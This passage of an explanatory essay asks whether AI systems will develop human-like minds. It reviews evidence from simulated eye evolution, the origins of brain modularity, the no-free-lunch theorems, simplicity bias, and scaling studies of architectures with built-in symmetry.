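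Another experiment kept the detection task but changed which parts of the eye could evolve. At first only the pupil could. It shrank almost to a pinhole, which gave a sharper image but let in little light, and performance levelled off. After 30 generations, the researchers let the genes for a lens mutate too. Performance dipped, but then proper lenses evolved and the pupil widened again, making images both sharp and bright. The pinhole was thus a response to a physical limit on eyes without lenses.

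Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the neural network and the sharpness of vision separately. Larger networks did better only if the eyes improved as well, because processing could not recover detail the eyes had not captured. More memory of past images could partly make up for a smaller network.

The simulation is a better guide to what selection can do than to what happened in nature. Each simulated animal faced one task, while a honeybee has to avoid obstacles and watch the movements of other bees. The simulated genes set traits directly, whereas real genes act together through development. The researchers ran each evolution experiment only five times, with different random starting conditions. They let navigators add receptors only in a horizontal row, which partly determined the shape of the four-receptor eye. That eye resembles the eyes of Strepsiptera, an order of parasitic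 insects, but most insects have ordinary compound eyes. Tiwary and colleagues think their simulation left out effects that make compound eyes successful, such as pooling signals from many receptors.

The study also provides more evidence about eyes than about minds. Adding an eye added a small network to process its images, but the researchers did not let the brain's basic architecture evolve.

### Where modules come from

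Brains are modular, meaning that their neurons form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Some explanations attribute this to the goal of survival, others to physical limits or accidents. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* mentions one such accident, the duplication of genes, which can produce repeated parts that have no advantage at first.

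In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing goals could explain why networks evolve separate parts. They evolved networks while switching between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. For example, a network might first have to report whether an image has an object on the left *and* the right, and some generations later whether it has one on the left *or* the right. If the goal never changes, a tangled network can survive as long as it gives the right answers. When the goal keeps switching, a network with separate parts for left and right has an advantage, because it only has to change how it combines their results. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a simple case and suggested why such switching also speeds up evolution.

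According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect behind this explanation appears only at certain rates of change and not in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change this way.

Clune and colleagues tested the idea that modules evolve because connections use up resources. They evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both sides. In one group, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured short connections, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. The task stayed the same for all 25,000 generations.

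The researchers measured modularity with a score that compares the number of connections inside clusters with the number expected in a random network. The typical score was 0.42 with connection costs and 0.18 without. Separate modules for the left and right inputs evolved in 56% of the runs with connection costs and in none of the others. The typical network with connection costs answered every case correctly, while the typical network without them answered 98% correctly. When the task changed from "and" to "or", networks that had evolved with connection costs typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65.

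A physical limit can therefore produce structure that selection for correct answers alone does not. The task also contributed, because it had two separable halves. When Clune and colleagues used a task that required considering all the pixels together, penalizing connections still increased modularity, but by less. An AI need not have this physical limit, because a connection in software has no length. But they got similar results when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length, and developers have reasons to keep that number down, such as the cost of running a network.

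Modules can also arise without evolution or a penalty on connections. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied why the human brain processes faces and objects separately. They first trained networks with the same architecture on one task or the other. *A tale of two lexica*, which extends the idea to how the brain represents words, reports that the network trained on faces was worse at objects than the one trained on objects, and vice versa. Dobs and colleagues then trained a network on both tasks. Its early stages served both, but its later stages split into parts for faces and parts for objects, much as in the brain.

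Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who worked on the study, told MIT News that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like" (*An optimized solution for face recognition*). The study is good evidence that a brain can develop a face module without being born with one. It doesn't rule out an innate module in humans, though, and the monkeys that preferred faces at first sight suggest that evolution provides at least a start. Random wiring might provide some of that start, and *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* explores this possibility.

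The researchers also chose tasks that matter to people. A network that didn't have to tell faces apart would gain little from a face module, so the result supports the idea that systems converge when they share a task. The combination of tasks seems to matter too. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) traced the human habit of seeing faces in everyday objects to a visual system that has to recognise both faces and objects.

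### Similar abilities in bird and mammal brains

Conversely, birds and mammals, which Solé and Seoane compared, have similar abilities but different brain layouts. Most neurons in a bird's forebrain are in clusters, while most of a mammal's cortex has six layers. Biologists have long debated whether the two groups inherited their more advanced circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately.

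Three studies in the journal *Science* addressed this question in February 2025. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, followed the development of neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, but the neurons in these circuits form in different places and at different times in the embryo. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

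The other two studies found that some of the components are old. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba and colleagues) found that neurons that dampen activity have changed little since the common ancestor of birds and mammals, while many of those that excite other neurons have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker and colleagues) compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found that some of the neurons that excite others are still similar in birds and mammals.

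These findings support the view that a task can force similar solutions, since evolution seems to have produced comparable circuits separately in birds and mammals. But birds and mammals inherited some of the same kinds of cell, and both had to survive on limited energy with slow neurons and a single lifetime of experience. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effects of the shared tasks from those of the shared limits. Dobs and colleagues trained their networks on human-like tasks without most of those limits, so the networks are better evidence of what the task alone can produce.

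## What the no-free-lunch theorems say about general learners

Dobs and colleagues' networks developed parts suited to their tasks. Some AI researchers go further and argue, usually citing the no-free-lunch theorems, that no learner can be good at everything, so each kind of task needs its own kind of design. If the theorems implied this, they would be a strong reason to expect a network built for goals remote from human life to be unlike a human mind.

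### Three theorems with one name

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the theorem about learning from examples. Suppose there is a finite number of possible inputs, and the correct label for each is either "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the others. Wolpert counted only mistakes on inputs outside the training set, since a learner could get the rest right by memorising them. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then for every learner, and for every training set that leaves some inputs out,

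average error on unseen inputs = 1/2.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, restate the theorem for noisy labels by giving each input its own probability of a "yes", with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average error is still 1/2, the same as tossing a coin, no matter how often each input comes up. With more than two labels, the average error is the same as guessing at random, for example 90% with ten labels. The theorem assumes all mistakes are equally bad and can fail under other ways of scoring.

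A year later, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search. A search algorithm looks for a high or low score by trying one point after another, using the scores so far to choose the next point. The theorem assumes that the number of points and the number of possible scores are finite, and it does not count repeat visits to the same point. With 10 points and 2 possible scores, for example, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to assign the scores. Averaged over all possible assignments, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given series of scores. An algorithm that moves towards high scores therefore finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than an algorithm that moves towards low scores. The theorem covers evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection.

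Textbooks often give a third version, in which every learner fails at some task that another learner can master. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote it from a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error over *all* inputs, seen and unseen, is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no mistakes on the same task. The proof starts from the same average as Wolpert's. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least 1/4, and some task must be at least as bad as the average. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) adds that on such a task the learner has at least a 1 in 10 chance of an error of 10% or more. If the chance were smaller, the expected error would be below 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than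 1/4.

Wolpert's theorem concerns a learner's average performance when all tasks count equally. The textbook version doesn't need that assumption, but it proves only that every learner does badly on some task, which may be one that nobody ever needs to solve.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate Wolpert's theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has to predict whether a bowl is tasty. It has tried six kinds, and none were tasty. The two remaining kinds differ only in smell, and there are four possibilities: neither is tasty, only the second is, only the first is, or both are. The table shows the share of mistakes for every guess the learner could make.

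| Guess for the two unseen bowls | Truth: no, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: yes, yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| No, yes | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes, yes | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If all four possibilities for the other two bowls are equally likely, "no, no" is no better a guess than the rest after six bad bowls, even though most people would choose it. The same is true if some of the first six bowls were tasty. There are 64 ways to label those six, and each leaves the same four possibilities for the other two, which makes 256 labellings in all.

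Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data and picking the algorithm that predicts that part best. Under Wolpert's assumption, picking the algorithm that predicts it worst works equally well on average.

### Whether each task needs its own kind of mind

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) is a recent example of the common inference. It cites the theorems in arguing that a single system that folded both proteins and laundry would be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. It also cites negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Researchers have observed negative transfer, and it may well be a good reason to specialise, but it does not follow from the theorems.

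The inference depends on the unstated premise that all problems are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if they were, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is impossible in such a scenario. This holds for specialists too, since even a network designed for proteins gets half of its unseen cases wrong when averaged over every possible labelling. A specialist can have an advantage only if some problems are more likely than others, and then the theorem no longer applies.

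*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more careful claim that any talk of general learning assumes some range of tasks. This is correct, so Cannell's "universal learning machine" cannot be universal in the strict sense. But the range could include everything people have ever needed to learn and a great deal more. Nearly all the labellings outside it would look random, and a learner loses nothing of value by failing to learn those.

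In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the equal weighting of problems as a mathematical tool, not as a claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. In the formula he considers central, a learner's expected performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it faces. This is calculated by multiplying the learner's performance on each problem by that problem's probability and adding up the results. Wolpert also argues that knowing some problems are more likely than others is not enough to determine which learner suits them, because all learners still perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to problems.

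Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average repeats the original assumption one level up, since it treats all ways of assigning probabilities as equally likely. They think Wolpert needs to justify that assumption. Wolpert is right that logic alone cannot show which learner is best. But to forecast what AI systems will be like, one can also use evidence about the world people build them in.

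Sterkenburg and Grünwald also separate learners that take in only data from algorithms that take in data and a set of assumptions. One such algorithm goes through a list of candidate rules and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

√(ln *F* / 2*n*),

where *F* is the number of rules and *n* the number of examples, provided the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the gap is less than 2 percentage points. The same algorithm can work on any task if someone supplies a suitable list. So a single learning algorithm throughout the cortex, as Cannell proposed, is compatible with the theorems as long as genes or earlier experience supply the assumptions. Neural networks are harder to divide up in this way, because their learning rule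 and their architecture both influence which solutions they find.

### Kolmogorov complexity and real data

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) reply that real problems share a common structure and that neural networks have an inductive bias that suits it. They describe this structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given piece of data. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

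One can prove by counting that simple data are rare. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits. Programs are strings of bits too, and fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*+1) of them have *n* − *k* bits or less. Each program prints at most one string, so the share of strings that one can compress by *k* bits or more is below

2^(*n*−*k*+1) / 2^*n* = 2^(1−*k*).

At most 1 string in 512 can be compressed by 10 bits, and at most about 1 in 6 × 10^29 by 100 bits. Wolpert's theorem gives every labelling equal weight, so nearly all the weight falls on labellings without any pattern.

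Real data are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary program, counting the code needed to unpack it. If the collection were random, the probability of compressing it that far would be less than 10^(−1,292,913,987). When they shuffled the data first, they could compress it only to 837 megabytes, which shows that much of the original compression came from patterns in the order of the data.

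The theorem is about labels, so the researchers compressed those as well. A trained network can help, because predictable labels take less space to record. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 90%, recording a yes/no label takes about 0.15 bits instead of 1. Using networks this way saved a good deal of space on most of the tables they tried and on two standard image collections, even after they counted the size of the network.

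Goldblum and colleagues also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose a dataset has *n* examples with random labels from *C* classes. Then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier satisfies

cross-entropy ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2 / *n*) × (*K* + 2 log₂ *K* + log₂(1/*δ*) + *c*).

Cross-entropy is lower when a classifier gives more probability to the correct labels. Giving each of the *C* classes the same probability scores ln *C*, which is 0.693 for two classes. *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier in bits, and *c* is a small constant. For a two-class classifier of a million bits and 100 million random labels, the bound is still about 0.686 when *δ* is 1%. With only a million labels, the bound falls to roughly zero, because the classifier is big enough to store them all.

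Wolpert's theorem is about cases the learner has not seen, while this theorem is about the labels the classifier is trained to fit. If there are far more random labels than the classifier can store, it cannot reproduce them. Learning fails here because the labels have no pattern that would let a small classifier describe them, and learning is possible when such a pattern exists.

### Tests of simplicity bias

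A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have one that works outside the field they were designed for. They took convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, and trained them on tables for tasks such as predicting clicks and flight delays. They turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per feature, so neighbouring pixels had no particular connection.

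The image networks did well on new rows. The researchers then calculated how much of this success simplicity could explain, using a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *K* is the length of a description of the trained network. With 50,000 examples and *δ* at 1%, a network with a 1,000-bit description will do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new cases than on its training data. With a 100,000-bit description, the margin is 83 points, which is too large to be useful. The trained networks were compressible enough for the bound to come close to their actual error.

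This is good evidence that a bias can work far from the field it was designed for. It is weaker evidence about the world in general, because people tend to fill tables with features they expect to matter. It also doesn't show that an image network is the best learner for a table.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. But GPT-3 had already learned from human text, so this result does not show whether the preference came from the architecture or the text.

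The researchers therefore generated strings of zeros and ones with GPT-2, an earlier language model, before it had any training. This time they measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the string when repeated. Untrained networks produced simple strings more often than chance would. For strings of 100 digits, however, the effect was tiny:

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
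|---|---|
| Random digits | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

Each average comes from 100,000 strings, so the difference between the first two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in this test, nearly all of the trained models' preference came from training rather than from the architecture alone.

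Researchers disagree about how much the learning rule contributes to the success of neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald attribute part of this success to gradient descent, which tends to reach especially simple solutions among the billions that fit the training data. Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of it to architecture, citing experiments in which networks did well on new cases without gradient descent.

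### How far one bias can go

Goldblum and colleagues recommend a learner that can represent almost anything but prefers simple answers. For example, the line *y* = *x* and the curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) pass through the same three points. Multiplied out, the curve is *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x*. Suppose the learner receives a penalty for each term, equal to the square of its coefficient times the square of its power. The penalty is 1 for the line and 9 + 36 + 9 = 54 for the curve, so the learner picks the line unless further data fit the curve better by enough to outweigh its larger penalty. In their experiments, a flexible formula with a penalty of this kind did about as well as, or better than, a simple formula on small datasets and a complicated one on large datasets.

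They tried something similar with two image networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the smaller network, GoogLeNet, was right 94% of the time and the larger one, ViT, 72%. On the much bigger ImageNet collection, ViT was ahead by 81% to 70%. A combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on ViT, matched the better network on both collections. On a third collection, CIFAR-100, it reached 72%, slightly below GoogLeNet's 75%. One learner could therefore handle both small and large datasets, but it contained two quite different networks.

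A learner could also choose among specialised designs automatically. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if the learner picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, that model's error on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The theorems are therefore no obstacle to a general learner made up of specialists.

Even if all of this criticism is correct, a learner still needs some bias to learn anything beyond its examples. But a single bias toward simplicity may be enough for a wide range of real tasks, so a learner does not necessarily need a different bias for each one.

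Specialised assumptions can still be useful, because a general simplicity bias may make a task learnable without making the learner as good as a specialist. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised networks when they receive tables, molecules and other structured data as text. The language models were competitive in some cases, such as when there were very few examples. But researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each found that text was not enough and added specialised components back in. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated".

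### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) raises this point against Goldblum and colleagues with the question "low complexity relative to what, and why". The usual answer is that switching languages changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. If a 1,000-bit program can translate from one language to another, no string needs more than 1,000 extra bits in the second.

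A difference of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but for the eight bowls of oatmeal it can determine which of the four possibilities has the shortest program, because one can design a language that favors any of them. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can matter a lot for short strings. In the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the weight of an explanation, so even 10 extra bits make a learner initially treat it as about 1,000 times less likely.

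The two tests on language models illustrate this because they used different languages. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 is simple in the language of the GPT-3 test because it has a short formula. In the language of the GPT-2 test, which only allows repeated blocks, it is as complex as it can be because it never repeats. Wording matters in practice too. Rezaee describes an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues in which a language model answered questions about the same graph, a set of points joined by links, described in different ways. Changing the description changed the model's accuracy by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

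Wolpert adds that replies based on Kolmogorov complexity don't refute the theorems, because those replies depend on the assumption that simple problems are more likely. He is right about the logic, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove mathematically what real data are like. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat 50% accuracy on average if simple problems are more likely in this sense, but they called that result "extremely weak". The best support for a simplicity bias is therefore that it has worked on many kinds of data.

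The architecture and past learning of a brain or a network act as its language, since they determine which patterns are easy to express. Two systems can therefore both be biased toward simple explanations but differ in which explanations are simple for them. So evidence for a general simplicity bias gives only limited reason to expect that an AI will form human-like concepts.

### Why a shared bias leaves room for different minds

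Learners that use the same language can also reach different conclusions if they see different data. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers sees only the label 0, so the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A learner with the same bias would very probably find the right rule if it saw a random selection instead. Similarly, a network trained on protein structures and a child growing up among people could both favor simple rules and still have hardly any concepts in common.

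Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A program that solves a Rubik's cube by trying every sequence of moves can be shorter than a booklet of human methods, but a person would take far too long to follow it. If two systems both prefer short programs, the one with more computing power could use a method that the other would have to reject as too slow, which fits Griffiths's argument about limited computation.

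A simplicity bias has even less to do with motives. A chess program that plays to win and one that plays to lose differ in length by only a few bits, so simplicity gives almost no reason to expect one over the other.

Architecture can even prevent a network from learning the simplest solution. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. They therefore cannot run many short programs that repeat a step as often as a problem requires. A transformer may instead learn a shortcut that works on familiar cases but fails on longer ones. A recurrent network, which can keep repeating a step, could learn the short program. The two networks could give the same answers on every training example despite having learned different methods.

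## How an architecture builds in assumptions, and whether one design serves every task

An architecture influences what a network learns mainly by fixing which units can exchange information and which connections must use the same weight. Each missing connection or shared weight rules out some functions. Ruling out functions the task doesn't need leaves fewer wrong solutions, so the network can learn from fewer examples. But if the architecture rules out a function the task does need, extra training cannot make the network compute it.

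### Convolution and recurrence

Convolutional layers, the classic building block for image networks, greatly restrict a layer's connections and weights. Suppose an image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers, and the next layer has 16 units at each pixel position, making 16,384 units. If every unit is connected to every number, the layer needs 3,072 × 16,384 = 50,331,648 weights, ignoring the constants. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around its own position, and units of the same kind use the same weights at every position. Each kind needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, so the layer's 16 kinds need 432.

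Using small patches assumes that a pixel matters mostly in relation to its neighbours, and sharing weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. For example, a filter that subtracts each number from the next turns 0, 0, 7, 7, 7, 7 into 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, where the 7 marks the edge. Because the same filter is applied at every position, moving the edge one place to the right, to give 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 7, also moves the mark one place, to give 0, 0, 7, 0, 0. This property is called equivariance, which means that the network's output transforms in step with its input.

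A fully connected layer could learn the same edge detector, but it would have to learn it separately for each position. It can, however, compare the left and right margins of the image directly, whereas a convolutional network with 3 × 3 patches needs 16 layers before any unit depends on both margins, unless the designers shrink the image along the way. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network would learn as well as before, but a convolutional one would lose most of its advantage.

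A recurrent layer reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. At each step it applies the same function:

new state = *f*(old state, next item).

This suits tasks in which the same rule applies at every step and a short summary of the past is enough. For example, one can check whether parentheses balance by adding 1 for each opening one and subtracting 1 for each closing one. They balance if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. A network that has learned this rule on 20 symbols can apply it to 2,000, as long as its state can hold the count accurately. But the state has a fixed size, so to recall a name from 5,000 words earlier, the network must have kept it in the state since then, even if nothing indicated that it would be needed. Recurrent networks of this kind are also slow to train, because each step needs the result of the one before.

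### Attention and equivariant layers

Attention, the central part of a transformer, provides direct access to earlier items instead of a summary. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each item: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one item's query with every item's key to get a score for each pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. If the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With values of 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 13.2, and most of it comes from the item with the highest score.

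Attention builds in the assumption that any item may be relevant to any other, and that their content determines how much. It has no built-in preference for neighbours. It also ignores order. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) explains that shuffling the items shuffles the outputs but doesn't otherwise change them. On its own, attention therefore can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers of language models add information about each word's position and usually block connections to later words. These additions are useful for sentences but not for a table whose rows have no natural order. Rezaee cites a proof that such a model can treat items as an unordered set if its developers replace both additions.

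Attention's flexibility is expensive. A text of 1,000 items has a million pairs to compare, and a text of 10,000 has 100 million.

Equivariant layers extend the idea behind convolution to other transformations, such as rotation in space. The energy of a molecule does not change when the molecule turns, and the forces on its atoms turn with it. For a network *f* that predicts forces from positions *x*, this means that for every rotation *R*,

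*f*(*Rx*) = *R* *f*(*x*).

Ordinary layers break this rule. For example, one common function turns negative numbers into zero. It leaves an arrow with coordinates (1, 1) unchanged, and a half turn then takes the arrow to (−1, −1). If the half turn comes first, the function turns (−1, −1) into (0, 0). Lippmann and Hamprecht describe several ways around this. One is to compute a number that rotation cannot change, such as the arrow's length, and use it to scale the whole arrow. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which also has length 5, so dividing gives (−0.8, 0.6), a quarter turn from (0.6, 0.8).

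Developers can instead train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data, a method called data augmentation. The network then learns the symmetry only approximately, whereas an equivariant network preserves it exactly, even for molecules unlike any in its training data. Human vision has no such exact symmetry, since people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces.

### Tuning a transformer to one task

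Even a small change to an architecture can alter its inductive bias. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard transformer is the best design for any particular task. They kept the layout of a small transformer and replaced only its non-linearities, the functions that let a network do much more than add up weighted inputs. These were GeLU, a smoothed version of the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and the softmax in attention. The replacements were curves made of short straight segments, whose shape training could adjust.

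The researchers first trained the weights and the curves together on one task, using most of the training examples for the weights and a held-out part, for example 20%, for the curves. Several networks with different random starting weights shared the same curves, so the curves could not simply adapt to the quirks of one network. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one. Better results on the same task meant the curves carried a useful inductive bias, and results on a different task showed whether that bias suited both tasks.

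The researchers tried this on eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence and checking parentheses. On addition and on a task with nested sums, the tuned networks learned two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks they also reached higher accuracy, depended less on their random starting weights, or needed fewer units.

Copying is trivial for a person, but a standard transformer trained to copy sequences of up to 10 items failed completely on longer ones. A known method of encoding position helped, and tuned curves helped further. However, the researchers had fitted those curves using sequences of up to 15 items, so part of the improvement may come from this extra information. Even with the tuned curves, accuracy still fell as the sequences grew.

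Few of the tuned designs' benefits carried over from one algorithmic task to another, and most that did were between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many tuned networks did worse on other tasks than a standard transformer. Teney and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, so some of these networks may just have learned more slowly.

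The results for language were different. The improvements were small, but they carried over well between datasets, including between English and code. The datasets were children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia, and computer code in Java and Python. On the stories, tuned networks did better than standard ones at 11 of the 12 sizes tested, with differences in accuracy ranging from −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points. Gains were somewhat larger for code than for ordinary text. Nearly all of the benefit came from replacing GeLU, while replacing softmax at best matched the standard design.

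Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is rarely the best design even among its close relatives, and that it suits language much better than algorithms. They present this as a challenge to the view of Goldblum and colleagues that one architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks. The challenge is fair, but it is weaker against the claim that one architecture can be good enough for those tasks, because the networks were tiny by current standards and the researchers acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data. They also did not try to fit one set of curves to several tasks at once, which would have directly tested whether the tasks conflict. The good transfer between English and code is little evidence about tasks remote from human life, because people wrote both for other people or for machines that people designed.

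### General methods against built-in symmetry

If more data and computing power can make up for a poor inductive bias, specialised designs may matter only for a while. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that can use more computing power eventually work best. Researchers usually plan as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve, but computing keeps getting cheaper. One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

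A more recent example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. Rotational symmetry holds in this domain, but Lippmann and Hamprecht quote the system's developers, who found that the architecture did not need this symmetry and dropped it "to simplify the machine learning architecture". Equivariant layers are also harder to tune, and they often run slowly because chips are built for large, plain matrix multiplications.

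But AlphaFold 3 shows only that a network can do very well without built-in symmetry, not how well an equivariant network would have done with the same resources. General designs also build in assumptions. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that transformers enforce a symmetry too, because attention does not depend on the order of its inputs.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, made the comparison that the AlphaFold example lacks. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using 34 million examples. For each kind they trained networks of many sizes and recorded the lowest error at each level of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The results closely followed a power law:

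error = *F* × *C*^(−*γ*),

where *C* is the compute, *F* is a constant and *γ* is the exponent. A larger exponent means that the error falls faster as compute grows. The researchers also measured exponents for the amount of data and for the number of weights. The last column of the table follows from the compute exponent, since halving the error takes 2^(1/*γ*) times as much compute.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Size exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
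|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 5.6 times |

Suppose built-in knowledge only halved the error at every scale. An unconstrained network with an exponent of 0.142 could always catch up by using 132 times as much compute. If computing keeps getting cheaper, this fixed multiple eventually becomes affordable, and the specialist's advantage is temporary, as Sutton argues.

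When the exponents differ, the multiple grows as compute increases. On the fitted curves, an unconstrained network needs about 7 times as much compute to match the error of an eSEN network trained with 10^15 operations. The multiple is about 490 at 10^16 operations and about 33,500 at 10^17. The larger multiples come from extending the curves well beyond the experiments, where the power laws may not hold. If the trend does continue, the specialised design becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper.

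The researchers also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry instead of building it in, by adding an objective that penalised wrong answers on five random rotations of each molecule. The compute exponent didn't change, and training took six times as much compute. In another experiment, they repeated 1% of the data 100 times. Data augmentation kept the unconstrained network from memorising the examples, but its exponent stayed at about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

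This is the best evidence in the debate that an architecture can matter more at larger scales, but it has an important gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers, the general design that has done best elsewhere, because training them was unstable. The four networks they tested also differ in more than symmetry. For example, GemNet-OC uses the positions of four atoms at once. Every network also had to fit on one graphics chip, which is far from the scale Sutton had in mind.

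Results from other fields are mixed. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, cites a study by Brehmer and colleagues in which equivariant networks beat others at a fixed amount of compute. It also cites a comparison on jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, in which equivariant transformers did better on two datasets. They made little or no difference on a third, where the task was to identify the kind of particle that started the jet. The guide recommends comparing architectures only after giving each its own best size, amount of data and training settings within the same budget. Even then, which architecture does best may depend on whether the budget is measured in operations, hours, energy or examples.

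Building a symmetry into an architecture seems most worthwhile when the symmetry is exact and central to the task, as with forces between atoms. Few symmetries in language or social life are so exact. A network for molecules might therefore need a quite different architecture from a language model, while a general assistant could do well with much weaker built-in assumptions.

### Mathematics as a test of specialised design

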